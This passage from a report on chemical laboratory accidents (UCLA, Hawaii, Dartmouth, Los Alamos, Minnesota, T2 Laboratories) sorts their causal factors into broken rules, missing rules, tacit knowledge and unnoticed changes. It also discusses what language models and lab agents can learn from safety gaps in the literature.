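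Collective knowledge better explains the missing lab coat. Two months before the fire, a UCLA safety inspector found people in Harran's laboratories without lab coats and wrote that they must wear coats when handling hazardous materials. The graduate student who accompanied him understood coats to be optional. The inspector later agreed that UCLA had no policy requiring them and that the safety manual only made recommendations. His manager said that professors were hard to convince, and "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did."

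So people at UCLA shared an understanding of which written requirements counted, and a newcomer would have learned it within days. This understanding was also hard to change. In November 2007 another graduate student, who was not wearing a coat, spilled burning alcohol on himself and spent about a week in a burns unit. When Baudendistel came to interview him in September 2009, nine months after the UCLA fire, the student was working at a laboratory bench, again without a coat.

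### The warnings that papers leave out

The day before her first attempt in October, Sangji e-mailed the postdoc to ask for his protocol. He thought he had probably printed out a procedure for a similar reaction that he found online. If he did, the procedure she received probably came from the research literature, where warnings are rare.

Grabowski and Goode (2016), in *Safety Policies of Peer-Reviewed Journals*, searched the author guidelines of 726 chemistry journals for the words "caution", "hazard", "danger" and "safety". Only 59 journals, or 8%, used any of them. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, describe these journals as requiring safety information, which slightly overstates the finding, because guidelines can contain one of these words without requiring anything. More journals linked to separate ethics guidelines that mentioned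 safety. Most of those asked authors to identify "unusual" hazards, and none defined the word.

Grabowski and Goode then read 100 articles from each of six journals, looking for compounds on lists of particularly hazardous substances. They counted 107 mentions and one warning. Their results for the individual journals add up to 97 mentions and three warnings instead, but warnings were very rare on either count. In one journal, the only "caution" in 100 articles was about using the results. A keyword search can miss precautions phrased in other words, so the true figure may be somewhat better.

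tert-Butyllithium was one of the compounds they looked for, according to Ménard and Trant. Those two authors argue that nobody can blame an untrained person for poor technique when papers that use the liquid rarely explain its dangers.

Soon afterwards, the American Chemical Society began requiring authors in its journals, from 2017, to "address and emphasize any unexpected, new, and/or significant hazards or risks", as Kemsley (2016) reported in *ACS journals enact new safety policy*. The wording was kept broad to suit every field, according to C&EN, the society's news magazine. Ménard and Trant criticised the qualification "as appropriate", which left the decision to authors and reviewers, and called for a new count to see whether articles had changed. Nobody appears to have published one, so it is hard to know whether the policy worked.

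The evidence since then is mostly anecdotal. A commenter on the blog Chemjobber (2016) noticed that a paper in the first 2017 issue of the society's leading journal described making two explosives without any hazard warning. Another reader replied that it had been submitted before the policy began. C&EN's *Safety correction in JACS* (2017) suggests that the journal issued a safety correction to the same paper within weeks.

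Even full compliance would leave a gap, because the society's guidance is aimed at experts. Sigmann (2022), in *Communicating Safety Information*, advises authors to highlight hazards beyond those known to readers "schooled in the art". This is sensible for a journal, since readers would skip the warnings if a paper repeated every common precaution. But it deliberately leaves out relational knowledge. Chemists have known for decades that tert-butyllithium catches fire in air, so an author could reasonably decide not to highlight it. Grabowski and Goode suggested the stricter test of flagging any hazard that a first-year graduate student repeating the work might not recognise.

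Experts can also share a false belief. A 2020 paper by James Firth and Ian Fairlamb, listed among the safety resources on the society's ACS Axial site, warned about a family of salts that many chemists had come to regard as stable. The researchers had made one of these salts by a standard published procedure, and about a gram of it had decomposed violently.

Safety corrections don't reliably reach readers. In *How Should Journals Address a Procedure That Turns out to Be Dangerous?*, Mulcahy describes searches for published safety corrections. One search returned about 6,700 records, only five of which were relevant corrections. The most productive found 17 among roughly 300. She also quotes a chemist's complaint about two reagents that papers had presented as safe or stable, although both can explode as solids. The journal's website showed the corrections, but the downloadable PDFs did not.

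### What a model can learn from papers

If a language model learned chemistry only from articles like those in Grabowski and Goode's sample, its training data would contain about 30 to 100 mentions of hazardous compounds for every warning. Real models also learn from safety data sheets, textbooks and online discussions, so most can probably state that tert-butyllithium ignites in air. Tests of hazard knowledge, covered later, give a better idea of how reliably models use such facts.

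The omissions matter more for new compounds, because the paper may be the only source. If its authors saw a sample decompose and did not mention it, reading the literature will not reveal the hazard. Agents that look up procedures can also miss corrections. One of Mulcahy's examples is a paper that gave a reaction temperature of 55 °C when it should have been below 5 °C. An agent working from an uncorrected copy could pass the wrong number directly to a robot.

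Papers also rarely report the minor failures that would reveal a weak technique. The postdoc's earlier trouble with plungers was recorded only because an investigator questioned him after a death.

Collins's account suggests that bodily skill may be the easier part for machines. An engineer can set a fixed limit on how far a motor-driven syringe moves its plunger, so the syringe never has to sense when to stop. But it can't detect a sticking plunger without a suitable sensor, and the engineer has to know that plungers stick to see the need for one.

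Collective knowledge is harder to handle. A model given the UCLA inspector's report would probably treat "must" as a binding rule. That would be an improvement on what people did, unless the model also treated the rule as evidence that everyone near its equipment was wearing a lab coat.

### Labelling the UCLA factors

The table applies the same sorting questions as for Texas Tech, so an unread instruction can still be a broken rule.

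| Causal factor | What existed in writing beforehand | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The needle was too short and the bottle was not clamped | The manufacturer's bulletin covered both | Rule broken |
| Sangji pulled the plunger by hand | The bulletin advised against it | Rule broken |
| She nearly filled the syringe | Chemists had a rule of thumb, but the quoted parts of the bulletin did not include it | Missing rule |
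| She had to judge by feel how far to pull | Nothing that could replace practice | Tacit knowledge |
| She tripled the scale without a formal review | No rule in the group required a review; Harran knew she planned a larger batch but not how large | Improvisation; missing rule |
| Nobody gave her adequate training with the liquid | State regulations required training on chemical hazards | Rule broken |
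| The group had no procedure of its own for the liquid | UCLA's safety manual required one | Rule broken |
| She wore no lab coat | An inspector had written that coats must be worn | Rule broken |
| The group did not require fire-resistant coats | Another manufacturer's guide recommended flame-retardant clothing | Missing rule |
| UCLA left known safety violations uncorrected | State regulations required timely correction | Rule broken |

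Six of the ten factors are broken rules, whereas the main problem at Texas Tech was missing rules. Only one is tacit knowledge, and following the bulletin would have made that skill largely unnecessary. The separate entry for fire-resistant coats matters because Harran believed that cotton was enough. A colleague tried to smother the flames with his own lab coat but had to drop it when it caught fire.

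A second coder could reasonably change several of these labels. The lab coat would be labeled a missing rule if an inspector's report doesn't count as a requirement, and the inspector's testimony supports that reading. The nearly full syringe would be labeled a broken rule if Baudendistel was right that the manufacturer's procedures covered it.

Sangji may also have already used the syringe that afternoon, in which case residue could have stiffened the plunger without her noticing and made her pull harder. She told a fire investigator only that she had pulled the plunger out too far, and UCLA's fire marshal did not keep the syringe as evidence.

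## Accidents in which the written rule was followed

Many of the written rules at UCLA would have helped if people had followed them. In other accidents, people did follow a rule. Researchers at the University of Hawaii stayed below a pressure limit, but the main danger was the gas itself. A chemist at Dartmouth College wore the kind of gloves that a supplier had wrongly recommended. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory packed radioactive waste according to their procedure, but one of the prescribed ingredients reacted with the waste.

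### A pressure limit for an explosive gas

On 16 March 2016, a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded in a basement laboratory at the University of Hawaii at Manoa. Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher, lost an arm. The explosion did about $800,000 of damage to the laboratory, according to UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)*. The university hired investigators from the University of California. *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (Merlic, Ngai and colleagues, 2016) covers the technical causes in one volume and the university's safety programme in another.

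The laboratory grew bacteria that feed on the three gases and make a raw material for bioplastics. In its usual set-up, the gases mixed only on their way into the culture, and the excess escaped through a fume hood. Ekins-Coward joined in October 2015 to develop a closed system that wasted less gas. Her supervisor, Jian Yu, had sent her a plan that kept the oxygen and hydrogen in separate lines. After she arrived, they decided to simplify the supply by mixing all three gases in a 50-litre tank, which held enough for about three days. They discussed the experiments every week but left no written risk analysis for the tank. They also did not practise management of change, in which industrial engineers review such alterations in advance.

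Between 1 February and 16 March, Ekins-Coward filled the tank eleven times, to pressures between 37 and 117 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), with the highest pressure in the last filling. Every mixture was in the explosive range. The bacteria needed more oxygen than expected, so she raised its share from about 20% in some early fillings to 38% in the tenth. She and Yu assumed that the fillings were safe because the tank was rated for 140 psig.

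A pressure rating protects people from a tank that bursts because it was overfilled. That could not have happened here, because the tank's design standard required it to withstand at least 504 psig and the regulators on the gas cylinders could not deliver more than 200. But Merlic and colleagues warned that when a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen ignites, the pressure can rise to as much as 20 times its starting value. By that figure, even the first filling, at the lowest pressure, could have reached about 1,000 pounds per square inch, roughly twice what the tank had to withstand. So none of the eleven pressures was safe, although a guard that compared each one with the rating would have passed them all.

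Other rules had the same weakness. Merlic and colleagues reproduced a sample SOP for preparing hydrogen mixtures in gas-tight containers. They did not name the laboratory that used it, but the method matches the one used here. The SOP's only precaution against ignition was "No flame is allowed in the room during the operation," and there was no flame in the room when the accident happened.

A university inspector visited in January 2016, when the tank was already in the laboratory, and noted only problems with documentation. The inspection checklist had two questions about storing gas cylinders and none about using them. The laboratory kept its hydrogen and oxygen cylinders about six metres apart, which satisfied the separation rule, but no written rule covered the gases after they left the cylinders. To fill the tank, Ekins-Coward added hydrogen and carbon dioxide on one side of the room,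 then carried the tank to the other side and added oxygen.

In the Hawaii accident, the researchers followed the number on the tank but broke the operating instructions that came with it. The tank was an inexpensive model for compressed air, and the instructions allowed only dry air and explicitly ruled out flammable gases. It is unclear whether either researcher had read them, but reading them would have been enough to stop the experiment.

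### The warnings in Hawaii

Ekins-Coward had asked relevant safety questions at the start, in notes for a meeting on 21 October 2015. She pointed out that several papers recommended keeping oxygen below the explosive limit. If the laboratory worked with higher levels on a small scale, she asked, "are they safe to scale up?" She also asked about a flameproof coat, existing SOPs, and whether she should write a risk assessment, which was normal practice in the United Kingdom, where she had trained. The investigators found no answers to these questions, and she raised no safety concerns in her later notes.

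A university technician could also have stopped the work. He replaced some cracked seals and assumed the tank was for air. He told the investigators he would have refused the job if anyone had mentioned hydrogen.

Weeks before the explosion, Ekins-Coward told Yu that she was getting electric shocks from the tank and from a smaller vessel of about four litres, which the laboratory used to grow bacteria in dishes. Neither vessel was grounded. Yu recommended wearing gloves at all times to prevent static, but people did not wear them regularly.

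On 15 March, the day before the explosion, she filled the small vessel with the same kind of gas mixture and pressed the button on its digital pressure gauge. She heard a crack, and the pressure dropped. When she opened the vessel, she smelled burning and found the dishes inside singed and broken. She reported this to Yu, who strongly advised her not to use that vessel again.

This was a very clear warning, because the gas had ignited and the large tank held much more of it under a gauge of the same make. But Yu's advice covered only the small vessel, and neither of them stopped the work with the tank. Even that advice did not last; investigators later found the small vessel in an incubator, holding live cultures at 60.5 psig.

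### What ignited the gas

Ekins-Coward told the Honolulu Fire Department that the tank exploded when she pressed the on/off button on its pressure gauge. The department concluded that a spark from the gauge's electronics had ignited the gas. It noted that the gauge was not "intrinsically safe", a certification for devices that cannot release enough energy to ignite flammable surroundings.

Merlic's team bought an identical tank and gauge and took them to a forensic laboratory in New Mexico. A thin steel diaphragm separated the gas from the gauge's electronics. The electronics could have ignited the gas only if gas had leaked into the gauge or current had leaked into the tank. The original diaphragm had survived the explosion, and it did not leak when the testers pressurised it with helium. They also found no stray current when they pressed the button.

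Next, an engineer charged himself to 4,000 volts with a static generator and pressed the same button. Nothing happened, because the gauge's plastic face doesn't conduct. He discharged only when he touched the metal housing. The tank stood close to the floor, so Ekins-Coward probably gripped the housing to steady herself as she pressed the button. Merlic and colleagues concluded that she or the tank was carrying a static charge, and that her touch caused a small discharge inside the stem of the gauge. The tank's paint insulated it well enough to hold a charge for some time.

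Hydrogen in air ignites at about 0.02 millijoules, and hydrogen in pure oxygen needs even less, but a person can barely feel a discharge of 1 millijoule. So the shocks that Ekins-Coward noticed were all far stronger than needed for ignition, and she could not have felt the weakest dangerous ones.

The static explanation is probably right, but the evidence has gaps. Nobody reproduced the ignition. The team first saw the laboratory 13 days after the explosion, when others had already moved much of the debris. They could not interview Ekins-Coward, and the university's lawyers did not let them cut open the surviving parts. The air at the test site was much drier than in Honolulu, where the investigators could not build up a noticeable charge by shuffling across a conference room rug. However, several people in the building had reported shocks. The news article on UCLA's page describes the tests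 as ruling out every cause except static, but the investigators said they could not exclude a stray current.

The estimate of the explosion's strength is also less certain than it looks. The investigators put the energy at the equivalent of 70.5 grams of TNT, based on a mixture of 55% hydrogen, 38% oxygen and 7% carbon dioxide. Those percentages match the measurement from the tenth filling, but the tank exploded before anyone could sample the eleventh.

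If the fire department was right about the spark, requiring certified gauges might have prevented the accident. Merlic and colleagues concluded that the lack of certification played no part, in which case the laboratory could have bought a certified gauge, complied with the new rule and had the same explosion. They recommended against storing explosive mixtures of hydrogen and oxygen at all, because so many things can ignite them. That rule would prevent this kind of explosion whichever account of the spark is correct.

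### Gloves that nobody had tested

Karen Wetterhahn, a chemistry professor at Dartmouth, was an international expert on toxic metals. On 14 August 1996, she transferred a small amount of dimethylmercury, a liquid used to calibrate certain laboratory instruments, from one container to another. *The Trembling Edge Of Science* (Endicott, 1998) reports that she worked in a fume hood and wore a lab coat, goggles and disposable latex gloves. One or more drops fell on her left glove. She finished the work, took off the gloves and washed her hands.

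She felt nothing unusual for about three months, then began to have bouts of nausea. Two months later, she was losing her balance and slurring her speech. Her blood contained 4,000 micrograms of mercury per litre, 80 times the usual threshold for poisoning. She fell into a coma within weeks and died in June 1997.

Her doctors and colleagues could date the exposure because growing hair takes up mercury from the blood, so a long strand contains a record of past levels. Her hair indicated a single large exposure in mid-August. Blayney, Winn and Nierenberg (1997) estimated in *Handling dimethylmercury* that between 0.1 and 0.5 millilitres had landed on the glove. Less than 0.1 millilitres absorbed through the skin is enough to cause severe poisoning.

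Three safety data sheets for dimethylmercury were available. Wetterhahn's supplier recommended "rubber gloves", so her latex gloves complied. The manufacturer recommended neoprene, a synthetic rubber, and another supplier recommended "chemically impervious gloves". Dartmouth's safety director, Michael Blayney, told Endicott that no glove is completely impermeable and that nobody had tested any glove against dimethylmercury.

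After the diagnosis, Dartmouth sent the seven types of disposable gloves from Wetterhahn's laboratory to a commercial testing company, which measured how long dimethylmercury took to pass through each one. It penetrated latex in 15 seconds or less, and perhaps instantly. Most of the others failed about as fast. Only a glove made of layered plastic film lasted, for more than four hours. According to *Dimethylmercury*, a federal hazard bulletin (Witt, 1998), neoprene also failed almost immediately, so following the manufacturer's advice would not have saved her either.

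Wetterhahn understood how toxic dimethylmercury was in general. She and a colleague, Kent Sugden, had read on the data sheets that it passed easily through skin and that small doses could kill. They first tried a safer mercury salt, and she turned to dimethylmercury only when the salt gave results she didn't expect. Sugden was nervous about dimethylmercury and stayed out of that part of the work. The salt later turned out to have been accurate enough.

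Some evidence against the glove advice did exist in 1996. The three data sheets disagreed, and none could have been based on a test of gloves against the liquid, because nobody had done one. Chemists already knew that a glove can resist one chemical and fail against another. Anyone who had asked for test results would have discovered that there were none, and could then have had a commercial laboratory run the tests. *The Need for Empirically Derived Permeation Data for Personal Protective Equipment*, an article on the Dartmouth case, argues that all recommendations for protective equipment should be based on such tests. This is a demanding standard given how many chemicals laboratories use, but it seems reasonable for a liquid that can kill in such small quantities.

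OSHA disagreed that Dartmouth had done everything the rules required. *Dartmouth Faces Fine Of $13,500* (Eddy, 1997) reports that the agency alleged three serious violations: too little training on the limits of gloves, an inappropriate choice of glove, and deficiencies in the chemical hygiene plan. Blayney replied that the college had met OSHA's requirements and taken all feasible precautions given what people knew. Chemistry World's *Looking back at how the death of Karen Wetterhahn changed lab safety* gives the fine as $9,000 rather than $13,500, so OSHA may have reduced it.

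OSHA required employers to choose gloves that suit the hazard, and latex did not. But nobody at Dartmouth could have checked whether a glove met that requirement, because the necessary data didn't exist. The supplier's instruction was the only one specific enough to check, and Wetterhahn followed it.

Correcting the safety advice proved harder than testing the gloves. In May 1997, Blayney and colleagues published their results and recommended wearing the layered plastic glove under a heavy outer glove made of neoprene or a similar material. In August, the US Department of Energy's *Death From Dimethylmercury Poisoning* (1997) relayed the advice to the department's laboratories from a newspaper article, but it recommended long-cuffed neoprene gloves and omitted the plastic one. Anyone who followed the notice would have relied on neoprene, which dimethylmercury penetrates almost at once. That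 same month, according to Eddy, a technical helpline that a toxicologist used for such questions still had no information on gloves for dimethylmercury.

### A procedure that created the hazard

The Department of Energy buries radioactive waste from nuclear weapons work at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed more than 600 metres beneath New Mexico. Late on 14 February 2014, a drum burst there and released plutonium and americium. A small amount reached the surface, and about twenty workers took small amounts into their bodies. The department buried no more waste there until January 2017.

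Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum about ten weeks before it burst. It held nitrate salts left over from processing plutonium, along with liquid that the workers had to soak up before shipping. Their written procedure, which the laboratory had revised in 2012, called for an organic absorbent, so they added a wheat-based cat litter. Wheat burns, and nitrates are oxidisers, which can feed a fire with oxygen. The mixture slowly heated up until hot gas forced the drum open.

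The Department of Energy's accident investigation board published its findings on the drum in April 2015. It traced the root cause to the laboratory's failure to carry out the requirements of its waste permit and the instructions of the department's Carlsbad office, which oversees the repository. Those instructions called for an inorganic absorbent, such as a clay-like mineral litter, which does not burn. Some accounts suggest that somebody heard "inorganic" and wrote "an organic". That is plausible, but it would explain only how the mistake entered the draft, not why the laboratory then approved the procedure and used it for more than a year.

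Whether anyone broke a rule therefore depends on whose work a coder examines. The drum's packers followed their procedure, but the people who wrote and approved it broke a higher-level rule. Asking the packers to follow instructions more carefully would have produced more dangerous drums.

This was probably the easiest of the three accidents to foresee. Chemists have long known not to mix nitrates with combustible material, and a reviewer could have found the error by comparing the procedure with the instructions it was supposed to carry out. According to the board, workers had also seen foam and coloured smoke coming from some of the waste as they packed it, and supervisors told them to wait for the reaction to finish.

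### Labelling the three accidents

The table applies the same sorting questions as before.

| Accident | Causal factor | What existed in writing beforehand | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | The researchers relied on the tank's pressure rating | A limit of 140 psig | Rule followed |
| Hawaii | They put hydrogen and oxygen in an air tank | The operating instructions allowed only dry air | Rule broken |
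| Hawaii | They began premixing the gases without a formal review | The university had no process for reviewing such risks | Improvisation; missing rule |
| Hawaii | The inspector did not question the tank | The checklist covered how to store cylinders | Rule followed; missing rule |
| Hawaii | Nobody grounded the tank | An industry standard for hydrogen piping required grounding, but the sample SOP did not | Missing rule |
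| Hawaii | Static charge built up on the tank or the researcher | Nothing that would have revealed it on the day | Unnoticed state change |
| Hawaii | Work with the tank continued after the near miss | No rule required a halt | Missing rule |
| Dartmouth | Wetterhahn wore latex gloves | The supplier recommended rubber gloves | Rule followed |
| Dartmouth | Nobody asked for test results for the gloves | OSHA required suitable gloves in general terms | Missing rule |
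| Dartmouth | The liquid soaked through a glove that looked intact | Nothing | Unnoticed state change |
| Los Alamos | Workers added wheat-based litter to nitrate waste | The procedure called for an organic absorbent | Rule followed |
| Los Alamos | The laboratory wrote and approved that procedure | Higher-level instructions called for an inorganic absorbent | Rule broken |
| Los Alamos | The closed drum heated up | Nothing that would have revealed it in time | Unnoticed state change |

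The label for the Hawaii pressure limit is the most debatable. A strict coder could object that the rating covered overfilling, not the hazard that caused the explosion. The label still seems useful because the researchers relied on the rating to judge whether the tank could burst. In the Dartmouth case, a coder who sides with OSHA would label the rule about test results as broken rather than missing.

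### Why an accident-free record proved little

Earlier work had gone well in all three cases, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it probably felt. Ekins-Coward had filled the large tank ten times without an explosion. If each filling had the same independent chance *p* of exploding, the chance of ten safe fillings in a row would be (1 − *p*)^10, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.26. So ten successes could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a risk of one explosion in every four fillings. The actual risk was not constant, because she kept changing the mixture and the pressure.

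The Dartmouth record was longer but even less informative about gloves. Endicott reports that about a hundred laboratories worldwide used dimethylmercury and that chemists had used it for more than a century. The known deaths, of two English chemists in the 1860s and a Czech chemist in the early 1970s, occurred during its synthesis, so they seemed to have little to do with handling a small vial. Because a glove is tested only when something spills on it, even thousands of transfers without a spill would have given no evidence that latex was protective.

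Workers at Los Alamos packed hundreds of drums of nitrate waste, and only one of those with wheat-based litter burst. The reaction in that drum took weeks to build up, and by then it had left the laboratory and the people who packed it had no reason to think about it again.

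## Changes to a procedure made without review

The workers at Los Alamos followed a bad procedure exactly, but researchers more often change a procedure that mostly works as they go, usually for good reasons. A mixture clumps, a supplier runs out of something, or the next experiment needs more material than the last batch gave. Langerman (2009), in *Lab-scale process safety management*, observes that scientific questions drive most of these changes. The changes tend to be small steps in temperature or concentration, or a different solvent, and they usually add no serious hazard. So researchers learn from experience to expect small changes to be safe, even though some are not.

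Procedures rarely show which changes to them would be dangerous. In 2004, MFG Chemical in Georgia tried to make its first production batch of a chemical it had tested at small scale. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a review of accidents with runaway reactions, reports that the first two test batches included a step for adding material gradually, but the production procedure left it out. Operators added everything at once, the reaction overheated, and nearly 200 families had to leave their homes. Adding the material gradually had also limited the heat in the tests, but nobody had recorded that as the reason for the step.

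Enlarging a batch can have a similar effect. In 2006, Synthron, a North Carolina company, received an order for slightly more of a paint additive than its usual recipe produced. Managers scaled up the recipe and added all the extra ingredient at the start. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this more than doubled the rate at which the reaction released energy. The resulting explosion killed one worker and injured 14.

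### Why a bigger batch behaves differently

Many reactions produce heat throughout the mixture, but the heat can escape only through the surface. A vessel ten times longer, wider and taller has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface area, so each litre has a tenth of the cooling surface.

A reaction runs away when it produces heat faster than the vessel can remove it, and keeps doing so as the temperature rises:

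*V* × *h*(*T*) > *U* × *A* × (*T* − *T*c)

On the left, *V* is the volume and *h*(*T*) is the heat each litre produces per second at temperature *T*. On the right, *A* is the cooled surface area, *T*c is the coolant temperature, and *U* measures how easily heat passes through the wall. The left side grows roughly exponentially with temperature, while the right side grows linearly.

The balance between the two sides can also be unstable. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, training material from the chemical engineers' institution, distinguishes a stable balance, where a slightly warmer mixture cools down again, from an unstable one, where it keeps heating up. The table uses illustrative figures to compare two cube-shaped vessels holding the same mixture at the same temperature. Each litre produces 20 watts, the reaction speeds up by 8% per degree, and each square metre of wall removes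 200 watts per degree of difference between the mixture and the coolant.

| | 10 cm cube | 1 m cube |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 litre | 1,000 litres |
| Cooled surface | 0.06 m² | 6 m² |
| Heat produced | 20 W | 20,000 W |
| How much colder the coolant must be | 1.7 °C | 17 °C |
| Extra heat produced if the mixture warms by 1 °C | 1.6 W | 1,600 W |
| Extra heat removed if the mixture warms by 1 °C | 12 W | 1,200 W |

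If the mixture warms by a degree, the wall of the small vessel can remove the extra heat this produces, but the wall of the large one can't, so the mixture there keeps getting hotter. The two written procedures could be identical except for the quantities. The danger is often greater in real large vessels, because stirring tends to be less effective at that scale and leaves hot spots.

### The Minnesota explosion

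On 17 June 2014, a flask exploded in a fume hood at the University of Minnesota and injured Walter Partlo, a fifth-year graduate student. He was making an azide, a type of nitrogen-rich compound that is often explosive. *More details on the University of Minnesota explosion and response* (Kemsley, 2014) reported that his research group had run the reaction at least ten times. The mixture tended to clump, so the group switched to a solvent that the literature indicated would help. Partlo and his professor, Andrew Taton, later wrote in a letter, reproduced in *A safety letter on TMS azide* (Chemjobber, 2014), that they were also working at roughly twice the published scale.

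The explosion happened on the second day, while the mixture was slowly heating. The magnetic stirrer had stopped and solids had settled at the bottom of the flask. Partlo was leaving the laboratory when he noticed that the thermometer was crooked. He reached into the hood, and the flask exploded before he could touch anything. He was wearing no protective equipment. He suffered burns, cuts from flying glass and an injured eardrum, but went back to work the following week, according to the University of Minnesota's *Lessons Learned*. The blast broke every side of the hood and an outside window.

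Nobody knows exactly what set off the explosion. The new solvent, or water it carried into the flask, may have reacted to form an explosive acid. Alternatively, the settled solids may have overheated once the stirrer failed. The solvent came from a newly opened bottle and was dry according to the supplier's data, which is some evidence against water as the cause but no evidence against a reaction of the solvent itself.

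Doubling a batch in a vessel of the same shape reduces the cooling surface per litre by only about a fifth, so lost cooling alone is a weak explanation. Stirring probably mattered more, because a magnetic stirrer has difficulty mixing a large mass of solids. The letter recommended mechanical stirring for this reason, along with batches small enough for the equipment to contain an explosion. William Tolman, who chaired the department, told Kemsley that none of its laboratories could have run the reaction safely on that scale.

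Tolman then set a limit of 5 grams. He and his colleagues had estimated the size of an explosion at various scales and compared it with what a hood and a standard blast shield could withstand. "Obviously, we're guessing here," he admitted in Chemjobber's *Minnesota professors respond on the 5 gram azide limit* (2014), though he hoped it was an educated guess. Another Minnesota professor, Ian Tonks, supported the limit but warned that people working below a cap can become complacent. An anonymous commenter objected that manufacturers build most laboratory shields to meet an eye-protection standard, not to contain detonations. If so, the 5-gram limit leaves a smaller safety margin than the department thought.

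It is debatable whether the group improvised, because the new solvent came from a published paper and they could fairly have said that they were following the literature. Anna Sitek, a university safety specialist who investigated the explosion, thought the group believed their changes were right but didn't know which questions to ask to find out otherwise. A later safety alert, the University of Minnesota's *Dangers of: Azide Reactions, Large Scale Reactions* (2021), tells researchers not to alter the ingredients of a hazardous reaction without their professor's approval. That rule would have helped only if the professor had thought to ask about the solvent.

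### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had never worked with reactive processes before. Between 2000 and 2001, the chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) found that this reactor never needed cooling and occasionally needed heating. This was misleading because the production reactor held 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). If the two reactors had been the same shape, each litre in the larger one would have had about one twenty-first of the surface area through which to lose heat.

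The chemist reported that his tests never went above 380°F (193°C). After the accident, the board had a laboratory heat the same recipe in sealed cells. Above 390°F (199°C), two of the ingredients, sodium metal and the solvent, began a second reaction that was far more violent than the intended one. The temperature rose by 1,300°C per minute, and the cells burst. The chemist would have discovered this reaction if he had tested about 6°C higher. He might also have found it through a 1960 patent on the board's list of related patents, which suggested that these two ingredients react slightly above T2's normal operating temperature.

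Full-scale production began in January 2004. The first batch produced unexpected heat, and T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction ran away in the fifth batch, and the tenth also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe for each of the first ten batches, so it could not isolate the cause. After the eleventh, it told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, T2 increased the batch size by a third, starting with Batch 42. The board found no record that anyone had analysed the change, but this is weak evidence that no one did, because the fire after the explosion destroyed documents about later batches.

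The reactor's cooling depended on city water and had no backup that an operator could use immediately. A single valve failure could stop the cooling, and T2 repaired parts only after they broke. An earlier version of the operating procedures told operators what to do if they lost cooling, but the version in use in 2007 no longer included those instructions.

On 19 December 2007, an operator was making Batch 175. He probably turned off the heating and started the cooling at the usual temperatures, but the mixture kept getting hotter. At 1:23 pm, he had a colleague phone the owners. The engineer returned and went to the control room to help, and at 1:33 pm the reactor burst. The explosion, equivalent to about 1,400 pounds (640 kilograms) of TNT, killed the engineer, the operator and two other workers, and injured 32 people, most of them at neighbouring businesses.

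The board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, although it could not determine which part had failed. The reactor also had a rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to release pressure. T2 had sized it for the gas that normal operation produced and set it to open at 400 psi. If it had opened at 75 psi, the mixture would probably have boiled off enough heat to prevent the second reaction. Once that reaction began, a disk of any size set at 400 psi would probably have been useless.

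T2 had made 133 of the larger batches before the one that exploded. By the same calculation as for the Hawaii tank, that record could not rule out a risk of about one explosion in 45 batches, or one roughly every 15 weeks at the rate of three batches a week that T2 had reached by December 2007. Like the spill-free transfers at Dartmouth, batches with working cooling gave almost no information about what would happen if the cooling failed.

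The board did not list the larger batch size among the causes, but it thought the change had increased the energy available and probably altered the need for cooling and pressure relief. The original recipe might also have destroyed the reactor if the cooling had failed at the wrong moment.

### A pilot plant nobody names

Langerman describes an explosion that destroyed a pilot plant, the intermediate stage between the laboratory and production, but does not name the company or give the date. Researchers had completed experiments at laboratory scale and then at kilogram scale, and they prepared an existing 400-litre reactor for the next stage. For that run, they used a new catalyst they had never tried in the kilogram-scale unit, and it generated much more heat.

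The reactor also had too little cooling for the reaction even when clean, and corrosion inside it had further reduced heat transfer. Its emergency vent was the wrong size. The operator saw the temperature climb rapidly but did not understand what it meant and took no effective action to stop the reaction. The catalyst seems to have been the decisive change, though Langerman's summary is too short to show whether the old catalyst would have been safe in that reactor.

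His account also appears to contain a chemical error, because the starting materials he lists would not normally give the product he names. The general story is plausible, but nobody can check it against an official report.

Detailed public reports on industrial research accidents are rare. Langerman wrote that laboratory and pilot plant incidents "are not well tracked" because they are small. The industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) collected some for a handbook, but its *Appendix A Cases* warns readers not to use them for statistics. Other public reports are very brief. The Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *Explosion during a chemical reaction* covers a Japanese reactor that exploded during the development of a cosmetics ingredient, but its few sentences on the sequence of events are not enough to work out what anyone had changed.

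### Labelling the three explosions

The sorting questions give these labels for the main factors:

| Accident | Causal factor | What existed in writing beforehand | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | The group changed the solvent without assessing the effect | Published letters warned that such solvents could form the explosive acid | Improvisation; missing rule |
| Minnesota | They made about twice the published amount | The department set a limit only afterwards | Improvisation; missing rule |
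| Minnesota | The stirrer stopped and solids settled | Nothing that would have raised an alarm | Unnoticed state change |
| T2 | Nobody identified the second reaction | A 1960 patent pointed to it | Missing rule |
| T2 | After early runaways, the company adjusted the recipe and carried on | No known rule required a halt | Improvisation; missing rule |
| T2 | The cooling had no backup | No known rule required one | Missing rule |
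| T2 | Operators had no instructions for a loss of cooling | An earlier version of the procedures had them | Missing rule |
| T2 | Part of the cooling system failed | Nothing that would have revealed it in time | Unnoticed state change |
| Pilot plant | Researchers used a catalyst they had not tried at kilogram scale | Unknown | Improvisation |
| Pilot plant | Corrosion reduced the cooling | Unknown | Unnoticed state change |

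The second reaction at T2 is the hardest to label. One of T2's own design consultants had recommended a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through what would happen if each part of a process deviated from the plan, but the board found no evidence that T2 ever did one. Such a study would probably have led to tests at higher temperatures, and T2 could then have easily written a temperature limit. A strict coder could still say that nobody at T2 knew about the reaction, so nobody could easily have written the limit.

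The stirrer is also a borderline case, because people noticed it had stopped, though apparently not in time to respond safely. The table omits Partlo's lack of protective equipment because the published accounts don't explain what his group's rules required.

### How management of change works

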